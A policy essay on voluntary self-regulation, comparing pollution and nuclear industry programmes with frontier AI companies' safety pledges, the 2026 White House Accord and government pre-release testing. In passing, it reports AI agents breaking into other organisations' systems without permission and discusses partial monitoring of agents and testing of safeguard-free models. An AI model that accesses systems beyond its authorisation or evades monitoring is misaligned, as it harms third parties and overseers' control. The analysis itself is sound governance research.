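Most threats of legislation apply to an entire industry, which gives each company a reason to let the others do the work. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) illustrates this with two identical factories that each emit 10 units of pollution. A regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 units to 16 and will impose a tax of $4 per unit if the factories do not make the reduction themselves. The table lists factory A's profit first and factory B's second.

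| | B takes part | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes part** | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
| **A stays out** | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

If both factories take part, they share the reduction and earn $96 each. But if B expects A to take part, B does better by staying out and earning $100. A then has to make the whole reduction itself to meet the target, which leaves it with $84. It still does so because refusing would bring in the tax and leave it with $64.

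A more ambitious target makes this arrangement fragile. If the regulator wants total emissions of 12 units, a factory that makes the whole reduction alone earns $36, the same as it would under the tax. It gains nothing by volunteering, so possibly neither factory will. Free-riders can also discourage the companies that do take part. Dawson and Segerson cite a 1997 European Environment Agency survey, which found that small and medium-sized companies often free-rode on agreements made through their trade associations. The agency worried less about these companies' pollution than about the risk that their free-riding would break up the agreements.

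*A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini, 2000) describes a "toughest firm principle": when companies negotiate as a group, the one most opposed to controls essentially determines the outcome. An authority that wants a strong measure from AI developers may therefore get more by negotiating with each of them separately, although the companies that agree will then worry about those that do not.

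### Penalties for broken pledges in an AI race

AI developers also compete to be first, which the pollution models leave out. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021; published in *Technology in Society* in 2022) uses game theory to model this competition. Two developers race towards a large prize over many rounds. In each round, a developer can take safety precautions, which cost money, or skip them and move faster. If a developer that skipped them wins, it may have a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

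In most of the paper's examples, skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. Two reckless developers then do better on average than two careful ones if the chance of disaster is below about 33%. Above that level, both would be better off if both were careful. But a careful developer loses the prize to a reckless one, so developers that copy whichever strategy pays best will still tend to become reckless until the chance of disaster reaches about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, they need outside help or an agreement for both to be careful.

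A penalty for all reckless behaviour works in this middle range, but it also discourages risk-taking when the chance of disaster is low and, according to the model, speed is worth the risk. Because regulators may not know which situation they are in, Han and colleagues let the developers decide whether to make a safety pledge, which takes effect only if both agree. A developer that breaks the pledge is slowed down as a penalty, either by its rival or by an outside institution. A developer that refuses to pledge faces no penalty.

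With this option, the developers mostly refuse to pledge when the chance of disaster is low. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, the most successful strategy is to pledge, keep the promise and punish a rival that breaks its own. A developer using this strategy takes precautions only if its rival also pledges, so a reckless rival gains no advantage by refusing. When the risk is higher still, most developers are careful even without a pledge. If a developer loses a lot by punishing its rival, some developers pledge and then break their word.

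These results favour voluntary pledges, but they rest on the strong assumptions that developers can see when a rival breaks its promise and that somebody can punish the rival by slowing it down. The model has 100 developers that meet in pairs and imitate success, whereas the real frontier has a handful of companies. It also includes only the developers' own gains and losses. If a disaster would also harm the public, recklessness becomes unacceptable at much lower probabilities of disaster than the model suggests. Most importantly, the pledges in the model carry penalties, which Han and colleagues suggest enforcing through legal contracts. The White House Accord and similar promises to governments have no such penalty, so the model does not support relying on them alone.

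### What happened without sanctions

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is one of the best-studied tests of self-regulation without penalties. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, which required all its members to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

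The codes specified what companies had to organise but not what they had to achieve. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each company decide how much. Members assessed their own progress every year and sent the results, signed by their chief executive, to the association. No outsider had to check the results. A member of the association's board called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote their 2000 study.

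King and Lenox used data from 1987 to 1996 in the EPA's Toxic Release Inventory, a public record of factory emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the amount they would expect for its size and line of business. This let them judge a company's management separately from the kind of chemicals it made.

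The study found that larger and better-known companies were more likely to belong to the programme, as one would expect if members wanted to protect a shared reputation. Companies that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to belong. After 1990, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Its rate of improvement rose after the programme began, but members improved no faster than before. This may be because the programme drew public attention to companies outside it.

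The evidence that members did worse is inconclusive. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, although this method relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly. King and Lenox were more confident that the programme had not made its members improve faster.

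The bargaining model helps to explain this result. A company that promises to reduce waste by an unspecified amount can spend as little as it likes on keeping the promise, so even a company that sees no threat of legislation can make one. High participation in such a programme is therefore weak evidence of how its members behave. *Policing Pollution* (Gunningham, 1994) had already identified collective-action problems in Responsible Care.

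The EPA's 33/50 programme, which began in 1991, asked companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. The agency promised that participation would be "enforcement neutral", meaning that companies that declined would get no extra scrutiny and those that joined would get no relief from normal enforcement. Releases had fallen by 50% by 1994, a year ahead of the target.

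Economists disagree about how much of the reduction the programme caused. Its targets used 1988 as the baseline, so any reduction in the three years before it began also counted towards them. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon concluded in 1999 that the programme had significantly reduced participants' releases, but Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna found in 2007 that the effect disappeared once they allowed for changes over time that affected companies generally. A falling total is therefore weak evidence that a voluntary programme works unless someone can estimate what the companies would have done without it.

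### What outside enforcement added

The American nuclear industry had a better experience. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other's plants and raise standards. The sociologist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about it *Hostages of Each Other*, because another serious accident at any plant could have threatened the whole industry. King and Lenox report that he considered INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

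INPO's members had the same shared-reputation motive as the chemical companies, but there were fewer of them. Government regulation also limited competition between them, so an operator that spent more on safety did not lose customers to a cheaper rival. INPO also had a strong regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a company, and the commission carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. A plant manager who ignored INPO's advice knew that it could reach an agency with the power to close the plant.

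This comparison of two industries cannot show which of their differences mattered most. One difference is that there are far more chemical companies than nuclear operators. Serious nuclear accidents are also too rare for a simple before-and-after count to measure success. Still, the comparison led King and Lenox to suggest that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and do not compete with it.

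Research on other industries suggests that pressure from public authorities can encourage self-regulation, but that some kinds of pressure work better than others. Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert (2008) studied self-regulation in the European plastics and paper industries and concluded that the threat of legislation had helped to bring it about. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) studied whether companies kept their commitments, using data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had promised the EPA that they would police their own compliance. Facilities were more likely to keep this promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record.

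The bargaining model assumes that a company which agrees will comply, so it does not predict that an explicit threat would weaken performance. Short and Toffel's results suggest that a company which signs only to escape punishment may do only enough to seem compliant. Officials therefore have reason to keep inspecting after a company signs. The results also suggest that voluntary measures are least useful for the companies that cause the most concern.

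By 2002, the chemical industry had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, Andrew King says the features of effective programmes include impartial checks, outside pressure from government or campaigners, and a forum where members can revise the rules. He also says that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care.

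### How AI differs

Some of the conditions that helped INPO also exist in frontier AI. There are few developers, and they know that a disaster caused by one could bring strict laws for all. Bhopal and Three Mile Island suggest that this shared risk influences companies most after a visible accident, when the public is angry and legislators are paying attention. An authority that wants precautions before the first disaster will have a weaker argument.

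Competition makes voluntary safety measures harder to obtain in AI. A chemical company that installs a filter pays for the filter, but a developer that delays a model may also lose customers to a rival that doesn't. That loss may be small if all developers wait and very large if only one does. Developers could agree to wait, but competition law may limit such agreements. It already restricted the Chemical Manufacturers Association's ability to punish members.

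The threat of legislation also varies between jurisdictions and over time. In the European Union, many duties are already law, so officials there can often rely on existing penalties. A developer that has done a safety evaluation for the EU can share it with an American agency with little extra work, which makes agreement easier even if Congress is unlikely to act. In the United States, a company that expected the FRONTIER Act to block new state duties had less reason to make concessions to state officials. The bargaining model predicts that companies will offer more if the new Congress seems more willing to regulate.

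Outsiders also know much less about AI companies than King and Lenox knew about chemical plants. King and Lenox had ten years of public emissions data and warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. No comparable record exists of how well each developer protects its model weights or how often its models escape their controls. Without one, a careless developer can get as much credit as a careful one for signing the same pledge.

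Free-riding can also do more damage in AI than in Dawson and Segerson's example. Their regulator cares only about total pollution, so one factory can make up for another by cutting its own emissions further. But even perfect security at one AI developer does not stop a thief from stealing a rival's model weights. If the danger comes from any sufficiently capable model, an agreement that covers most developers may leave much of the risk in place, and the company that stays out may be the one whose precautions matter most.

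## Do AI companies keep the promises they make to governments?

AI companies have made four main sets of joint promises to governments: the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments of 2024, an international code of conduct with a reporting scheme, and the Accord of September 2026. None carries a penalty of its own. On the public evidence, companies have mostly kept the promises that are easy to keep or help them sell their products. There is much less evidence that they have kept harder ones, such as protecting model weights. Several leading developers have also weakened their most demanding promise, which was to stop if a model became too dangerous.

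### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies made the first set of promises in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, including Nvidia and IBM, followed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The three-page document contained eight commitments:

1. test models for dangers by "red-teaming", in which experts try to make a model misbehave;
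2. share information about risks with other companies and with governments;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. develop ways to identify AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on what models can and cannot do;
7. study the risks of AI to society;
8. use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The commitments applied only to future models. The July version covered models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that stayed behind its rivals could release new models that the commitments did not cover. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

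The White House created no way to monitor compliance, and only the sixth commitment required companies to tell the public anything. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to assess compliance by scoring all 16 companies on what they had published.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. Weight security, for example, became three indicators: whether the company keeps its weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of them separately scored each of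 the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest with 13%. Scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying AI-generated media | 92% | Many companies scored because they made no audio or image models |
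| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 companies reported what their models could do |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered all the listed risks |
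| Work on major social problems | 35% | No company showed that it had helped citizens to understand AI |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | Ten or eleven companies scored zero |

The paper's average score for weight security is 17% in its summary, where 11 companies score zero, and 23% in its detailed results. The averages differ because the data-analysis company Palantir gets full marks in the detailed results instead of zero. Weight security is the lowest-scoring commitment on either figure.

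The bargaining model would predict this pattern. A company has a commercial reason to keep a promise to describe its AI model's capabilities, because the description also advertises the model. It has less commercial reason to describe how it monitors its own staff for spies, because doing so attracts few customers.

### What the scores leave open

A zero in this study means the researchers did not find enough public evidence that a company kept its promise, though it may have done so in private. A company may also have good reason not to publish details of its defences, since they could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that each weight-security indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more than they do.

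The scores can also be too generous. A company earned a point for a document describing a practice, and nobody checked whether its staff followed the practice. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. The high score for identifying AI-generated media partly results from the scoring method, but the eight companies that make audio or image models still averaged 84%.

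The study does not show how much the pledges changed what companies did, because a company that would have tested its models anyway gets the same point as one that started because of its promise. Wang and colleagues had only one set of scores and no comparison group, unlike King and Lenox in their study of the chemical industry. Their results give some reason to doubt that signing made much difference. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

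Companies' own accounts are weak evidence that they kept their commitments. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models that anyone could read. Salesforce, a business software company, cited its rewards for finding security flaws but did not say whether they covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues rejected both claims. They praised Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken, which at least gives outsiders something specific to dispute.

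### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The next set of promises was easier to check. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed with the British and South Korean governments to publish safety frameworks similar to those that California and New York later required by law. The signatories came from more countries than before and included Samsung and Naver of South Korea, Mistral of France and Zhipu of China. More organisations have since signed, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

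According to a UK government press release, each framework would set the threshold at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" and state how the company would stay below it. If no measure could keep the risk below that threshold, the company promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies would set the thresholds themselves, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and publish them before the Paris summit of February 2025.

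Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed ten of the 16 original signatories, including xAI, which had only a draft. IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi were missing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve published frameworks, including some from companies that joined after the summit.

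The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test and found that most signatories had failed to keep at least one part of the promise. It named Meta among them, although Meta had published a framework. The group campaigns on the issue, and its test does not distinguish a company that missed one detail from one that did nothing. But the group is right that a published framework may still leave out much of what the company promised to include.

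*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, examines the contents of the twelve frameworks in much more detail. It uses 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions.

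Their central test is whether a framework contains clear "if-then" rules. For example, a company might write that if a model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, its filters must block 99% of test attempts to get that help. An outsider with access to the test results could check whether the company had kept that rule, but could not check a promise of "appropriate" safeguards against "severe" risks.

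Most of the frameworks are closer to the second example. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic down to 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

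These percentages compare what the frameworks promise with a demanding standard that SaferAI researchers had themselves proposed in earlier work. They do not measure how many promises the companies have kept, so a company could score 8% and still do everything in its framework. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field, but they calculate that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

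A framework also cannot show what happens inside a company. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about model security months earlier and that the company had ignored them. OpenAI had published a framework by then, but reading it would not have revealed the dispute.

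The most recent grades come from the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strong action on AI risk. The index gave Anthropic a B- for its safety framework, the highest mark in that category, and failed DeepSeek and Mistral. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, mostly from public information. Several of the reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. Mistral objects that the method penalises companies that let anyone download their models, because their customers can add their own safety controls. The institute and SaferAI both rank Anthropic first and find that even Anthropic falls short, but they share many concerns about AI, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unrelated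 studies.

### How a company can change its own promise

A company that writes its own framework can also change it without any government's agreement. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, states that the companies' approaches "may evolve" as long as they explain the changes publicly. Some revision is necessary, since a test written for the models of 2024 may be useless for those of 2026. But Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments or made them less specific without a clear justification. If a company publishes no log of its changes, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the changes improved the framework or weakened it.

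Anthropic made the best-known change in February 2026. The company had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that a new version dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic did not need permission for the change and faced no penalty.

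The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, and that some of the four companies had made their pledges depend on what competitors do. Its reviewers thought these changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

There is a serious argument for such a condition. If a careful developer pauses and its rivals do not, the rivals may reach the same dangerous capability a few weeks later with weaker safeguards. The careful developer then loses customers and influence without making anyone safer.

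The condition also removes most of the pledge's value. Suppose three developers are within a few weeks of each other and each promises to pause only if it has a clear lead. Each then builds a model that crosses its danger thresholds. None has a clear lead, so none pauses, even if all three would have preferred to stop together. The promise takes effect only when one developer is far ahead, which is when pausing would hurt it least. The conditional pledges that worked in Han and colleagues' model were mutual and carried penalties, and the companies' revised policies have neither feature.

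A policy of continuing without adequate safeguards is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks exceed the threshold. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text lets it change its approach, and nobody is responsible for deciding whether a change goes too far. The original pledge still had some value because it was specific enough for outsiders to notice when Anthropic withdrew it, whereas a company that had only promised to "consider" a pause could have made the same decision without revising its pledge.

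Revisions also matter in states, such as California, that require developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A developer that weakens its framework reduces what the state can enforce, so cautious lawyers have a reason to keep the next version vague.

### The G7 code and its reporting scheme

The G7 group of large democracies published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. Its 11 commitments cover matters such as risk management, security, data protection and transparency, and many overlap with the White House and Seoul promises. Companies had signed the American pledges individually but did not sign the code that way, so it was unclear at first who had promised to follow it.

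A reporting scheme has partly solved this problem. Since 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has invited companies to answer standard questions about how they apply the code, and it publishes their answers. This makes companies easier to compare, because they all describe the same practices at about the same time. Companies still choose whether to take part and write their own answers, as chemical companies did when they assessed themselves under Responsible Care. The scheme therefore leads to more disclosure than the 2023 pledges did, but it does little to show whether the answers are true.

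### The Accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is shorter than any of these texts. The chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Its main content fits on one page. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish four layers of control:

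- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, in areas such as cyberattack and biological and chemical threats, and that stop it from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls;
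- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The clause on hacking is a response to recent events. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

The structure resembles the one banks and other large companies use to control financial risk. It addresses a weakness in the safety frameworks, in which Stelling and colleagues had found few signs of internal audit or other independent oversight. If a signatory actually gives an outside auditor access to its systems and a board committee acts on the findings, it will have gone further than most of the frameworks did.

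Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the Accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps in it into law.

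Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign the Accord. Both companies had joined the 2023 and 2024 pledges. They are also two of the largest cloud providers, so the Accord leaves out much of the computing power that other companies' models run on.

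On 3 December 2026 the administration's AI task force met the signatories and set dates. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to do three things by 31 December: form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

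These dates are an improvement, because a company that has not hired an auditor by 31 December will have missed a specific deadline. But the order of the steps is odd. The companies will hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may at first have nothing definite to audit against. A board committee that meets in January will review controls that have barely begun to operate.

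### Does the Accord repair the faults of 2023?

Wang and colleagues traced many of the problems with the 2023 pledges to their design. The wording was vague, the companies all made essentially the same promises although they did different things, and the public had no way to verify most of them. The Accord does better on clear wording than on fitting promises to each company or letting the public verify them.

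| Fault in the 2023 pledges | The Accord | The dates set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | Names a team, an auditor and a board committee, but does not define "robust" controls | Add deadlines, but leave the content of the minimum standards open |
| Same terms for different companies | Has one text for all six, including Nvidia, whose main business is chips | No change |
| No public verification | Does not require companies to publish audit results | Companies must announce their control process, but audits and board reviews can stay private |

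The new wording makes it easy to tell whether a company has the right committees, but does little to show whether its models are safe. An auditor under the Accord assesses whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Suppose a developer monitors 5% of what its agents do. An auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring works as designed, even though it would miss most attempts by the agents to break into another company's systems. The codes of Responsible Care had a similar weakness.

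The uniform terms matter less than they did in 2023, because most of the signatories now do similar work. But Crowell & Moring point out that the Accord is also presented as representing companies that deploy frontier models, and there are far more of those than developers. Some deployers, such as a hospital that uses a chatbot, have little need for a board committee on biological weapons.

Wang and colleagues could score compliance with the Accord much as they scored the earlier pledges. If the companies announced the appointments, the researchers could record that each company had a team, an auditor and a committee, and would probably give high marks. They could not find out what problems the auditor had found or whether the company had fixed them. The White House might ask to see the reports, but the Accord does not oblige a company to hand them over.

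### How much freedom should a promise leave?

Defenders of loose promises can point to how quickly the technology changes. A precise rule written in 2023 might have covered chatbots but not agents that break into other companies' systems. Wang and colleagues add that such promises let companies try different methods, aim at something other than avoiding fines, and follow one set of practices in several countries. Governments and companies can also agree on a pledge quickly. Trump opposes new federal legislation on AI, and the Speaker of the House said in September that a congressional task force's earlier proposals had been "rendered obsolete" by new technology. Under these conditions, without a voluntary federal pledge there would probably have been no federal measure at all.

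Voluntary promises can also become the basis for law. The safety frameworks began as company policies, and both the EU's code of practice and California's statute now build on them. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the Accord a start and said the companies would do more.

Critics reply that a company can take credit for a promise as soon as it signs, whether or not it keeps it. Signing may also weaken the threat of a law, as in Glachant's model. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The Accord may also make some cooperation harder. It commits the companies to meet regularly and agree on standards, and Crowell & Moring warn that this could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development.

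The critics have the better evidence on whether companies can be relied on to take costly measures without a penalty, given the low scores on weight security and the weakened pledges to pause. The argument for flexibility supports letting companies choose how to reach a goal, but most of the faults that researchers found do not come from that freedom. A developer can choose its own security methods and still state which risks it will not accept, who can order a pause, and what it changed in the latest version of its framework.

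Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, saying what they did about each part of it and whether they would have done so without the commitment. For the Accord, that report would be due at the end of March 2027, but the Accord does not require one.

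## How do governments get to test models they have no right to inspect?

The Accord does not require its signatories to let the government test their models. In the United States and Britain, officials still need the developer's permission to examine a model before its release. They get it through agreements in which the developer gives access in exchange for expertise, information and goodwill.

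### What each side gives

CAISI's agreements let it evaluate a model before and after public release and do other research with the developer. When it announced the latest agreements in May 2026, CAISI wrote that developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none at all. Testers want these versions because when a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, they can't tell whether it lacks the skill or has only been trained not to use it. A criminal who got around the refusals, or a spy who stole the model, could use whatever skill it had. Testers also need the normal version to find out how hard it is to get around the refusals.

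Some tests require information about the safeguards. When OpenAI had UK AISI test its protections against biological misuse in 2025, it provided non-public details of how they worked and versions of its models with some of those protections switched off. This saved the testers from having to rediscover what OpenAI's engineers already knew.

In return, the developer gets help that it cannot easily buy. Government testers may know from classified sources how foreign attackers work, and CAISI's newer agreements allow testing in classified settings. The developer also gets one main point of contact in government, where several agencies might otherwise make separate requests. Outside tests can make its safety claims more believable. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives this as a reason for inviting outside testers, along with finding blind spots.

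The developer and officials see the results, but the public sees only what CAISI or the developer publishes. Experts from other agencies can take part in CAISI's evaluations and give feedback through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

The developer decides when to launch, even if the test results are bad. The testers can explain what they found, and the developer can fix the problem and ask them to test again. Officials who are still worried can ask the developer to limit the release, as they did with GPT-5.6.

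Both sides have secrets to protect during a test. A developer doesn't want its model to leak, and testers don't want the developer to see their questions, since it could train the model to do well on them. Questions about weapons may also be classified. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, in March 2026 on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a method that hides the evaluator's prompts from Google. Google DeepMind researchers expect the method to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments.

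Even a well-run test shows only part of how a model behaves. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to use test results to learn much about a model's behavior in settings the testers did not try. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, added that results become less accurate when testers move from single models to groups of AI agents, because more things can vary. A developer can therefore gain considerable credibility from a government test that rules out only a few dangers.

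### How the American agreements grew

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, these agreements already covered joint safety assessments and research on reducing risks. The Trump administration kept the agreements but renegotiated them to match the commerce secretary's directions and its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which gave CAISI the lead on national security tests.

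On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. That number shows that developers were cooperating regularly, but it does not show how often a test found a serious problem or what the developer did about it.

The threat of a law may have helped persuade the companies to agree to testing. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* points out that the announcement came one day after reports that the administration was considering mandatory reviews before release. Those reports gave Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, as the reason. The companies can hardly have negotiated their agreements in a day, so the reports did not cause them. But the companies probably knew about the discussions, and agreeing voluntarily would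 give them a good argument against mandatory reviews.

Anthropic had a further reason to stay on good terms with the Commerce Department. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to loosen its models' limits on autonomous weapons, and the two were still in court when Anthropic renegotiated its testing agreement.

### The order of June 2026

The executive order of 2 June 2026 added another route to early access, with the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, in a leading role. Under White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the process works as follows:

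1. Several agencies develop a classified set of tests for cyber skills, and the NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

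The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer than that. Suppose a developer gives a model to the government on 1 March and to a group of banks and utilities on 31 March. The banks and utilities can then look for weaknesses in their own systems before criminals get the model. But the order creates no licensing requirement, so the developer can give the government less time or refuse to take part. The order also covers only models with advanced cyber skills. A model that was good at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking would not qualify, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

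Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May, and the White House had already invited leading AI executives, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Trump rejected the draft hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks objected. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14. Apart from the length of access, the signed version was much the same.

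A 90-day window would have given testers time to find a flaw, wait for a repair and test again. It would also have delayed developers' releases for longer in a market where rivals release new models every few months. Either window is voluntary, and a company that will accept a 30-day delay may refuse a 90-day one, so the longer window might have led to less testing. Agencies can use the time better if developers let them prepare before the final model is ready.

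Companies may feel less free to refuse as more of their rivals take part. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, warns that a widely used voluntary scheme can become the expected standard. It adds that developers outside the United States may have trouble at home if they submit models to an American intelligence agency. Because the threshold is secret, a developer may not know whether its model qualifies until it asks.

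### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details, including the confidentiality rules and how to choose trusted partners, and they finished on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and officials briefed a larger group of companies on 4 August. But the White House had no plan to publish the framework, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and no public version appears to have come out since.

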